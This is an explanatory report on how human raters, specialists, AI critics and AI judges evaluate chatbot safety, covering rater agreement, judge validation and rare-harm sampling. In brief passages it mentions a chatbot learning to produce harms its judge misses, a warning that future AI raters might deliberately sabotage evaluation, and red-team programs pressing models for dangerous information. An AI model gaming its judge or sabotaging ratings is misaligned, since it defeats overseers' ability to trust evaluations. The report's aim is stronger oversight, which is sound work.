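In interviews afterward, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and gave high scores if it couldn't. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. C emphasised the user's culture and wanted the chatbot to state its limits. A gave a higher score than C in 52% of comparisons and a lower score in 15%.

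The specialists disagreed most clearly about boundaries. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for this factor. A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. C told the interviewers that a reply earned a high score only if it reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply recommended professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues attribute this to different clinical philosophies, but their rubric probably contributed. A score of 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A reply that sensibly recommended a therapist but had no disclaimer fit neither description. C's scores make sense if C took "No disclaimer" literally and gave such replies a 2.

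A better rubric would have one question on whether the reply includes a disclaimer that it comes from an AI, and another on whether it oversteps into diagnosis. Anyone can answer the first question. Whether a chatbot should include the disclaimer is a policy decision, and the developer shouldn't leave psychiatrists to settle it through their scores.

The researchers' account of C's views on harm is also doubtful. They write that C considered the replies the most harmful, because C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm. But in their rubric, a 5 on these scales means no foreseeable harm, so either C considered the replies the safest or C used the scales backward.

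### Can averaging fix the disagreement?

Jafari and colleagues argue that neither averaging nor recruiting more raters can resolve such disagreement. Their own figures partly contradict this. The overall ICC was 0.269 for one psychiatrist, but 0.525 for the average of all three. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

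If further psychiatrists were like these three, nine would be enough to reach 0.77. Reaching 0.75 for the boundaries factor alone would take 32, which is hardly practical.

A reliable average can still be useless. Suppose half of all psychiatrists give a reply a 2 because it lacks a disclaimer, while the other half don't require one and give it a 4. The more psychiatrists a developer hires, the more certain it can be that the average is 3, a score that none of them would give. The researchers are right that averaging can't decide which standard a chatbot should meet. But it can reduce the effect of careless mistakes, and it can make up for differences in strictness if the same raters judge every reply.

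Three raters are also too few to show what caused the disagreement. Each outlook had only one representative, so a difference between A and C could come from clinical philosophy, personal habit or their reading of the rubric. The interviews took place after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have found principles to fit scores they had given for other reasons. None of them rated the same reply twice, so it is unknown how consistent each one was. The researchers acknowledge this last problem and call for more studies with other experts.

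The invented messages probably added to the disagreement. Each was a single message from a user with no history, and B pointed out that two psychiatrists might imagine different people behind it. When treating a patient, a psychiatrist can ask more questions or look at the patient's records. The HealthBench data also suggest that missing context causes some disagreement, though probably not most of it. B told the interviewers that "There's no blood test for a good response", and psychiatrists would still have no such test if they were given more context.

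### Specialists who agreed

Three specialists in chemical and biological safety agreed much more closely in *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They scored how well a model resisted in each of 50 conversations where a program repeatedly pressed it for dangerous information, and how useful each of 50 replies to hazardous questions would be to someone planning harm. They did not see the models' names or an AI judge's scores. The ICC was 0.91 for resistance and 0.85 for harm.

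These figures are uncertain because each sample had only 50 items, but the lower bounds of their 95% intervals, 0.85 and 0.76, are still far above the psychiatrists' results. The specialists agreed less when they chose among three verdicts, such as safe, borderline and unsafe, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.68. High agreement doesn't prove that they judged the danger correctly.

One specialist was consistently stricter, giving average scores 7 to 12 points below the others' on a 100-point scale. Psychiatrists A and C differed overall by about 0.55 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is a similar gap relative to the length of the scale. So differences in strictness alone can't explain why one group has a high ICC and the other a low one.

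The available studies differ in so many ways that their agreement figures can't be ranked:

| Study | What the specialists judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, analysed by Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a reply met one written criterion | 77.5% of cases undisputed |
| OpenAI | Whether a reply to a person in distress was desirable | 71–77% |
| Jha and colleagues | Replies to questions about pregnancy, on three-point scales | Weighted kappa 0.45 for correctness, 0.14 for communication |
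| Jafari and colleagues | Mental health replies, on five-point scales | ICC 0.087–0.295 |
| Jin and colleagues | Resistance to dangerous requests and usefulness for harm, on 100-point scales | ICC 0.85–0.91 |

### Why agreement varies so much

One likely reason is the range of replies in the sample. ICC compares the raters' disagreement with the differences between replies, so it falls when the replies are similar. Suppose the variance from psychiatrists' disagreements is 0.5. If most replies are harmless and the variance between them is only 0.15, the ICC is 0.15 / 0.65, or 0.23. If the replies range from harmless to lethal and the variance between them is 2, the same amount of disagreement gives an ICC of 2 / 2.5, or 0.80.

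Something like this probably happened in the psychiatry study. The three psychiatrists' average scores for severity were 4.32, 3.94 and 4.73, where 5 means no foreseeable harm. They evidently considered most of the replies fairly safe, which left little variation between replies for the ICC to measure. The safety specialists saw a broader mix, from firm refusals to detailed hazardous answers. A simple test of this explanation would be to add some plainly dangerous replies to the psychiatrists' sample and have them score it again. Anyone who reports an ICC should also report the spread of the scores and the average distance between raters.

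Specialists also agree more on facts than on how an answer is written. Jha and colleagues give the best evidence, because the same three experts judged both in the same 59 answers. They agreed much more on correctness than on tone and clarity, though their agreement on correctness was still only moderate. In the psychiatry study, correctness had an ICC of just 0.204, so asking about facts doesn't guarantee agreement.

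Clear scoring levels may also help. Jin and colleagues divided each score into four parts and described what different levels meant. For harm, the levels ranged from no information, through textbook knowledge, to content that someone could act on. A specialist can more easily compare a reply with a textbook than decide whether it shows "minimal emotional attunement", as the psychiatrists had to. The weakest part of the harm score was innovation, where one specialist's average was 9.8 out of 25 and the others' were 4.4 and 4.1. How novel a dangerous idea seems depends heavily on what the specialist has already read.

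Better wording doesn't remove all disagreement, however. In the HealthBench data, criteria about what a reply should do produced somewhat more disagreement than factual ones, but all the measured features of wording and length together explained only about 1% of the overall disagreement.

### Cost, independence and secrecy

Specialists can't read every output. If three of them each spent five minutes on every one of 100,000 outputs, they would need 25,000 hours in total. This would cost about $2.6 million at $105 an hour, the average that Mercor gives for its jobs, or $8.75 million at the $350 an hour that one psychiatry listing offered. Finding enough hours might be harder than finding the money, because many specialists also see patients or run laboratories.

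A developer can save a lot by sending specialists only the outputs that need them, but it then controls what they see. It may also choose the specialists, pay them, write their instructions and decide whether to hire them again. Even if a psychiatrist gives an honest opinion on every case, the result can still be misleading if the developer leaves out the worst cases or publishes only favourable comparisons.

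Developers can reduce this problem at little cost by committing to a sampling method and main comparison before the specialists begin, and by publishing the result whatever it is. They could also let the specialists add their own cases and publish objections to the company's summary. Paying specialists for completed reviews, with no bonus for a favourable verdict, removes one incentive to favour the company.

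Secrecy can be justified. Jin and colleagues restrict access to their prompts and raw model outputs because the material is hazardous, so outsiders need approval before they can repeat the specialists' work. Jafari and colleagues used invented conversations, which contain no real users' data, and released the replies and individual ratings. A developer that can't release private or dangerous conversations can still publish the rubric, the number of cases, how it selected them and how often specialists disagreed. Confidentiality rules should let specialists report a serious danger to someone outside the product team.

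### When specialists are needed and how to record disagreement

A developer needs specialists when generalist raters can't judge a possible serious harm without professional knowledge, or can't look up the answer in the time they have. It also needs specialists to set the reference labels for such cases, because without those labels it can't measure what its generalists miss. Generalists can handle simple checks, such as counting emojis or confirming that a reply contains a disclaimer.

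Specialists should give a short reason for any serious concern. Jafari and colleagues suggest that they also state their general approach before they start, so the developer can see whether the scores follow it. The developer should then find out what each important disagreement is about, because the remedy depends on it.

| What the specialists disagree about | What to do |
|---|---|
| A fact, such as the safe dose | Check the current guidelines and correct the reference label |
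| Missing information, such as the user's age | Supply it, or judge the reply separately for each likely kind of user |
| What a chatbot should do, such as always giving a disclaimer | Choose a policy, record who chose it and why, and keep the dissenting scores |

Discussion can settle the first two kinds of disagreement, but it may only hide the third. If C gives in and changes a 2 to a 4, the agreement figure improves, but the user still gets the same reply. The record should therefore keep C's original score alongside the final decision.

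The any-flag rule also suits severe warnings from specialists. If two doctors call a reply harmless and a third says it could kill a child, someone qualified should check the third doctor's reason before the reply counts as safe.

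## AI help for raters and AI judges

A language model can assist a human rater by pointing out possible faults, or it can act as an AI judge and give the verdict itself. In the fever medicine example, an assistant might write that the dose is twice the usual maximum. The rater could look this up before choosing a score, and so would have a chance to catch a mistake by the assistant. An AI judge would score the reply, perhaps without anyone ever reading it, and any mistake in its score would go straight into the results.

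### How developers train a critic

Researchers call an assistant that writes criticisms of another model's answers a critic. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe an early one, CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-4 to find mistakes in computer code. They trained it as follows:

1. A contractor takes code written by ChatGPT, inserts a subtle bug and describes it.
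2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The new critic writes several critiques of the altered code, each quoting passages and commenting on them.
4. The contractor ranks these critiques, noting whether each one found the inserted bug, missed other serious problems or invented any.
5. A reward model learns to predict the rankings, and further training adjusts the critic until it writes critiques that the reward model scores highly.

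This is also RLHF, so it carries the same risk that contractors will approve a confident but false critique. The inserted bug reduces that risk because the contractor knows at least one thing that a good critique must mention. Contractors agreed with each other about critiques more often when they had a description of a known bug. A developer could train a medical critic in much the same way by having doctors insert wrong doses into otherwise good replies.

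OpenAI could also control how many faults CriticGPT reported. A search program generated 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer lists of faults, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training a chatbot. Accepting quite a few false warnings makes sense for severe harms, as long as raters don't start ignoring the warnings.

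### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

For comparison, contractors reviewed the same kind of code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per task. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries. Fifty minutes is far more than the three minutes some Bard raters had, so extra time alone does not close this kind of gap.

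In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only from one safe folder. CriticGPT flagged that a user could get around the restriction by giving another folder a similar name. It also exaggerated several minor problems in the same code.

Other contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. Their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques by contractors working alone. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing false warnings. A contractor who edits this way is unlikely to report a serious fault that the critic has missed.

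McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another rater read the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates how much CriticGPT helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and some raters may have believed a false criticism.

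CriticGPT was much less useful on hard competition problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, and critiques from an early version did not help them significantly. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce the correct programs, while the critic had only one attempt at finding the bugs. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but a critic is still least likely to help where the chatbot's mistakes are hardest to find.

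### AI-assisted fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested an AI assistant for raters and an AI judge on the same task. People recruited through Prolific decided whether each of 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini was accurate. A separate group of high-quality raters provided the reference labels.

An AI rater judged the same sentences. It split each one into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and the most common verdict became the final one. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that reached this verdict.

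Overall, the AI rater was more accurate than people, but not on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It judged 60.5% of these correctly, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the human raters. Jain and colleagues therefore let people judge these sentences and kept the AI's verdict on the rest.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
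| Majority vote of raters | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people deciding the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

These gains may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, and some raters in the last row had already practised in earlier rounds. Even the best combination got about 165 sentences wrong. Judging from the published percentages, the AI rater was confident about roughly 125 of those, so the method did not send them to a person to check.

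### When raters follow a wrong assistant

People who trust an assistant too much may do worse with it than without it. Jain and colleagues studied this over-reliance by showing different groups of raters different parts of the AI's output on sentences where its confidence was low.

Without help, raters were right 71.3% of the time when the AI's own verdict was correct and 61.5% when it was wrong. Raters who saw only search results and quotations scored 79.3% and 64.0%, but only the first improvement was statistically significant. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was correct, scoring up to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, this fuller help did not significantly improve accuracy. Raters saw several on-screen warnings that the information could be misleading, so warnings are not enough to prevent these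 errors.

The researchers also showed some raters two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. This did not cause over-reliance, but it did not help either. There was a lot of text, and raters may have ignored it.

The effects changed as raters gained experience. By a later round, raters' unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made raters significantly less accurate on the uncertain sentences. A developer that tests an assistant once, on new raters, may keep using it after it starts making them less accurate.

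Measuring over-reliance on an AI assistant requires a control group that works without it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) counts a participant as over-relying whenever they accept a faulty AI draft. Participants' feedback in that experiment was generally less accurate on tasks with planted errors. But people also miss errors without help, so a count of accepted faulty drafts can't show how many of the misses the assistant caused.

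An AI assistant can also mislead a rater by failing to flag harm. Suppose a rater working alone catches 60 of 100 harmful replies. Her assistant points out the harm in 50 of them, and she accepts 45 of its warnings. If she reads the other 50 replies as carefully as before, she catches 30 of them, for a total of 75. If she instead treats a reply without a warning as safe and catches only five of those 50, her total falls to 50, below the 60 she catches alone.

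Raters who use the same AI assistant may also rate less independently. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This was a tiny feasibility study and the narrower range could be chance, but a developer should not treat four such ratings as four independent opinions.

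Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. A rating firm could record each rater's verdict before and after they see the AI assistant's output. If raters often change correct verdicts to wrong ones, the firm should change or remove the assistant.

### How an AI judge scores and how to test it

A developer gives an AI judge the conversation, the reply and a rubric, and the judge returns scores in a fixed format. Jin and colleagues used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge how well chatbots resisted dangerous requests and how harmful their answers were. For each score, the judge gave up to 25 points on each of four criteria, and a program added them up. Other judges are specialised models that only sort replies into safe and unsafe.

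To validate a judge, the developer has people label a sample of replies and compares their labels with the judge's. The sample should not include replies used to write or adjust the judge's instructions. If the labels are safe and unsafe, the comparison gives a miss rate and a false alarm rate. If they are scores, the developer needs to check whether the judge ranks the replies in the same order as people do, and whether its scores are higher or lower than theirs. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

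Jin and colleagues compared their judge with the average scores of three specialists, who had agreed closely with one another.

| | Resistance to dangerous requests | Harmfulness of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with specialists | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Specialists' average score | 59 | 42 |
| Judge's average score | 83 | 60 |
| Judge's score minus specialists' | +23.8 | +18.4 |

The judge ranked the items much as the specialists did, but its scores were far higher. This made it too lenient on resistance, where a high score means a safer model, and too severe on harm, where a high score means a more dangerous answer. If a company required an average resistance score of 80 before release, these conversations would pass on the judge's scores and fail badly on the specialists'.

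Subtracting 24 points would not solve this, because the gap was 17 points for conversations that the judge called safe and 40 for those it called unsafe. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to compare models, not to measure absolute risk. Even the comparisons are uncertain, because the specialists scored only 50 items of each kind and the 95% interval for the harm correlation runs from 0.38 to 0.79. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so a current one might do better.

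### Different judges miss different harms

Two judges can flag about the same share of replies and still disagree about which ones are harmful. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) asked five open models harmful questions, sometimes with documents that contained the answers. Three specialised judges then classified the replies. LlamaGuard (Meta) and WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) had a kappa of 0.66, which the researchers consider substantial agreement. ShieldGemma (Google) had only moderate agreement with each of the others (0.47 and 0.48).

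| Subject of the question | Flagged by LlamaGuard | Flagged by ShieldGemma | Flagged by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Fraud | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Biological weapons | 4.0% | 17.0% | 21.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma almost never flagged fraud, probably because it checks replies against only four policies: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. A developer that validated it on a sample with little fraud would not notice this gap. The results are the shares of replies each judge flagged, so they don't show which judge was right. The test also leaves out medical and legal advice, so it can't show whether any of these judges would flag a reply that gives a wrong dose.

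Indira Saravanan and Fraser recommend choosing an AI judge that fits the application and, where possible, using several judges with human oversight. They counted a reply as unsafe if two of their three judges flagged it. For severe harms, it is safer to count a reply as unsafe if any judge flags it, since the other judges may not cover the subject.

The same researchers got much better results on a narrower task. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 a reference answer and had it decide whether each reply matched. On a sample of 100, Claude agreed with human annotators 95% to 96% of the time. This suggests a developer can improve a judge by giving it the facts it needs. If the rubric includes a table of safe doses, for example, the judge only has to compare two numbers, although the table must be correct.

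### How hurried labels spoil a judge

A judge can score well in validation by repeating the mistakes of the people who labelled the sample. Suppose a developer checks three judges against the only labels it has, the majority verdicts of Jain and colleagues' raters, which were right 80.6% of the time.

| Judge | True accuracy | Agreement with the raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 80.6% |
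| As accurate as the AI rater, with mistakes unrelated to the raters' | 87.7% | about 73% |
| Copies all the raters' mistakes | 80.6% | 100% |

The second figure in the last column includes the cases where the judge and the raters are both right (0.877 × 0.806) and those where both are wrong (0.123 × 0.194). The developer would choose the third judge, even though it is the least accurate.

The same thing can happen while a developer adjusts a judge's instructions. If hurried generalists passed 30 wrong doses and the judge flags them all, the validation report will show 30 false alarms. The developer may then reword the rubric until these "errors" disappear, and the judge would miss wrong doses in every conversation it reads, including many the generalists never saw.

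Specialists can prevent this without relabeling the whole sample. They can start with the replies where the judge and the generalists disagree, then check some where the two agree, since both may have missed the same harm. They should also read the judge's reasons. Jha and colleagues found that their AI judge's scores for the maternal health chatbot were comparable to the experts', but its written feedback differed from theirs in systematic ways. They used the judge alongside the experts rather than as a replacement.

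### Reading everything, with some of the same faults

The best argument for AI judges is that they can read far more outputs than people can. In the earlier example, a doctor who scored 1,200 of 100,000 outputs at random found about one of the 100 harmful ones. An AI judge that caught only 40% of harmful outputs would find 40 by reading all 100,000, though someone would still have to sort out its false alarms. A judge also doesn't get tired, and the developer can run it again after every change to the chatbot. AI was also more accurate on Jain and colleagues' sentences than the people they recruited.

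The main objection to AI judges is that they may share the chatbot's faults. If both models learned an outdated dose from similar training data, the chatbot will recommend it and the judge will approve it. AI assistants for raters have this problem too. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which proposes AI tools for the crowd-sourced fact-checking system on the social network X, concedes that tools for human raters could make the same mistakes as AI note writers.

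An AI judge can be harsher, rather than more lenient, on chatbots from its own model family. GPT-4o-mini's harm scores were 7.9 points above the average of five other judges for answers from GPT models, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points above it for answers from other model families. One possible reason is that more complete answers get higher harm scores, and the judge may find answers from related models more complete.

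If a developer trains a chatbot by rewarding it for passing one judge, the chatbot may learn to produce the harmful replies that this judge misses. Jain and colleagues suggest that a combination of human and AI raters may be harder to exploit, because each can catch some of the other's mistakes, but they warn that future AI raters might deliberately sabotage the process. Developers can reduce the faults that judges share with the chatbot by using judges from other companies and giving them information the chatbot didn't have, such as current medical guidelines.

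### Dividing the work

AI judges are most useful as a first screen. Suppose a judge reads 100,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful, and catches 80% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. It flags 2,078 replies, 80 of them harmful. Qualified reviewers who spend five minutes on each flagged reply need about 173 hours. If they recognise 90% of the harmful ones, they confirm 72. Reading all 100,000 replies at the same speed would take more than 8,000 hours.

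Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, used a similar sequence to find risky moments in recordings of AI agents operating phones. Their first stage screened 14,684 steps and flagged 885. In 477 recorded checks of proposed cases, reviewers marked 384 as correct and 59 as wrong, and skipped 34. The reviewers could see the first label, so their checks were not independent. The figures also don't show how many risky moments the screening missed.

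A developer can reduce both problems by adding a random selection of unflagged replies to the reviewers' queue and hiding the judge's verdicts. Any harmful reply that reviewers find in the random selection is one the judge missed. In the example, 1,000 random replies would probably include none of the 20 that the judge missed, but they would very likely reveal a large gap, such as a failure to flag fraud. The queue should also include replies on which the judge was uncertain.

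People who review the random sample need at least as much knowledge and time as those who review the flagged replies. If they can't recognise a wrong dose, they will confirm the judge's mistake. When they do find a miss, the developer should identify the kind of harm the judge missed, correct the judge's instructions and rerun it on all 100,000 replies.

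## Rare harms and sample size

Even careful raters can read thousands of randomly chosen replies, find nothing wrong, and approve a chatbot that harms people every week. If one reply in 10,000 recommends a dangerous dose, a random sample of 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of containing no such reply.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a share p of all replies are failures, and a developer draws n replies at random. The chance that none of them is a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

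(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a sample would contain no harmful outputs less than one time in twenty, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. A sample with no harmful outputs is consistent with a true rate of zero or one just below the bound.

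The table applies the rule to a chatbot that gives 900 million replies a week, as in the earlier example with one question per user. The last column assumes raters spend three minutes on each reply.

| Replies read, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week at that bound | Rating time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 9 million | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 900,000 | 150 hours |
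| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 90,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 900 | 150,000 hours |

If the sample contains one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with three failures it is about 7.8/n. The bound applies only to the kind of use the developer sampled. If raters never see chats from healthcare workspaces, their ratings can't bound the failure rate there, however many other replies they read.

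### Correcting for rater error

The rule of three assumes that raters recognise every failure. If they miss 30%, only 70% of failures can show up in the results, so the developer needs 30,000 / 0.7, or about 43,000, replies in which raters find no failures to bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000. If they miss 60%, it needs 75,000.

False alarms also make it almost impossible to get a sample with no flags. Suppose raters with a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 1% read 30,000 replies, three of which are real failures. They will flag about two of the failures and about 300 acceptable replies. A better-qualified reviewer could check all 302 flags in about 25 hours at five minutes each, a small addition to the 1,500 hours of rating.

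A developer that can't recheck the flags can instead correct the overall rate for known rater error. Raters' flags consist of the failures they catch and the acceptable replies they wrongly flag:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

This correction works well for common faults. If the same raters flag 8% of replies as sycophantic, the corrected figure is (0.08 − 0.01) / 0.69, or about 10%.

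The formula works badly for rare harms. In the sample of 30,000, it gives the right answer of 1 in 10,000 only if the developer knows the false alarm rate almost perfectly. If the developer assumes 1% but the rate is really 1.1%, raters will flag about 332 replies, and the formula will give a failure rate 15 times too high. If the rate is really 0.9%, the formula will give a negative number. Chance alone moves the number of false alarms by about 17 either way, far more than the two real failures that raters caught. For severe harms, somebody therefore has to recheck the flagged replies.

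### How many users are in crisis

Some rare kinds of conversation involve many people. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement about sensitive conversations estimated how many users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. The announcement did not give a total number of users, so the table uses the 900 million that Cox reported in 2026 and assumes they all use ChatGPT every week.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages | Messages in a random 30,000 |
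|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 | 0.01% | 3 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,350,000 | 0.05% | 15 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,350,000 | 0.03% | 9 |

The groups overlap, so adding their numbers would count some cases twice. The suicide figure for messages is broader than the one for users because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

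These are rough estimates of what users write, and they don't measure how often ChatGPT answers badly. OpenAI called them an initial analysis that may change materially, and warned that small differences in measurement have a large effect on such low figures. If its detection system wrongly flagged 0.05% of ordinary users, most of the 0.07% would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, but its announcement didn't include the rate of false alarms or of missed cases.

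To show that fewer than 1% of replies to messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania are harmful, raters would need to review 300 such replies and find none harmful. The estimates suggest that a developer would have to sample about three million messages at random to get that many.

### Why people miss rare targets

Rarity may also make raters worse at recognising the failures they do see. Psychologists have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

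One explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something unusual. Suppose a rater mentally scores how suspicious each reply seems. Acceptable replies average 0 and harmful ones average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If she flags everything above 1, she misses 16% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable ones. After a long run of acceptable replies, she may start flagging only those above 2. She then misses 50% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones, although she can tell the two apart as well as before.

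*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity made people much less willing to report a target but did not significantly affect their ability to recognise one. The drop in willingness was not reliably smaller among professionals than among novices. Smaller studies reported larger drops, which may reflect publication bias, so the true effect could be weaker than the published average.

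Trained specialists also miss rare targets in their real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case didn't belong. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed.

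The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so rarity wasn't the only difference between the two conditions. But Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought a real patient was waiting for the result.

Majority voting can also fail when harms are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Probably far fewer than 10% of chatbot replies are harmful.

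A particular type of harm can be rarer still. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to see. Still, raters who see many insults and very few wrong doses could similarly miss a larger share of the wrong doses.

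### From pictures to text

No published experiment seems to have measured whether content moderators or chatbot raters miss more harm when it is rare. The evidence for this effect comes mostly from people looking at pictures, so applying it to text relies on analogy.

The analogy is worth taking seriously. Raters may read hundreds of acceptable replies in a row, often under time pressure, and learn to expect another one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) blame most such misses on drifting attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, and attention can drift during reading too. But some causes may not carry over. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people in some experiments get into the habit of pressing "absent" too quickly. A rater who has to criticise a reply and score it from one to seven can't do that so easily.

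Some studies of pictures don't find the effect either. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, neither experts nor novices missed targets more often when the targets were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

Rarity could also push raters in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include milder cases. A rater who hardly ever sees a dangerous reply might also start flagging harmless ones. When people get feedback after every answer, they tend to miss more of the rare cases instead. Yet the students in Epping's reanalysis got no feedback during the main task and still missed more of the rare cells, possibly because the researchers had told them how rare the cells were.

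A developer could test this on its own raters by mixing the same 50 harmful replies into two queues, one with 50 acceptable replies and the other with 4,950, and dividing each queue among many raters. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* offers another design that uses text. Students decided whether each of 240 statements was part of a mental illness, and for half of the students, the share of clear cases fell from a third to about 4% during the task.

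### Sampling more where harm is likely

A developer can find more failures with the same number of ratings if it samples risky subjects more heavily. In stratified sampling, it first sorts all replies into groups, or strata, for example with an AI judge. It then draws a random sample from each group and weights the results by the group's real size:

overall rate = sum of (group's share of all replies × failure rate in the group)

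Suppose 1% of replies concern medicine or a personal crisis, and one in 200 of these is a failure, compared with one in 100,000 of the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.005 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 6 in 100,000. The table shows what raters can expect to see in 30,000 replies.

| | Replies read in a random sample | Failures among them | Replies read in a stratified sample | Failures among them |
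|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine or crisis | 300 | 1.5 | 15,000 | 75 |
| Everything else | 29,700 | 0.3 | 15,000 | 0.15 |

With 75 failures, the developer can estimate the rate for risky subjects fairly well and see what goes wrong. To estimate the overall rate, it has to apply the weights, because the unweighted rate of 75 failures in 30,000 replies is about 42 times the true overall rate.

The drawback is a weaker check on all other replies. If raters find no harm in a sample of 15,000 of these, the upper bound on their harm rate is 1 in 5,000, compared with about 1 in 10,000 under random sampling. Harms that nobody thought of in advance will mostly be in this group, so a developer should keep a large random sample of it, even if raters find it dull.

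### Putting known failures in the queue

Adding 300 harmful check items to a queue of 30,000 replies raises the share of harmful replies from about 0.01% to 1%, which may help keep raters alert as well as test them. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely use inserted cases for quality audits.

If raters miss 15 of 50 inserted replies, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 19% to 44%. The developer has to remove the inserted replies before calculating how often the chatbot fails.

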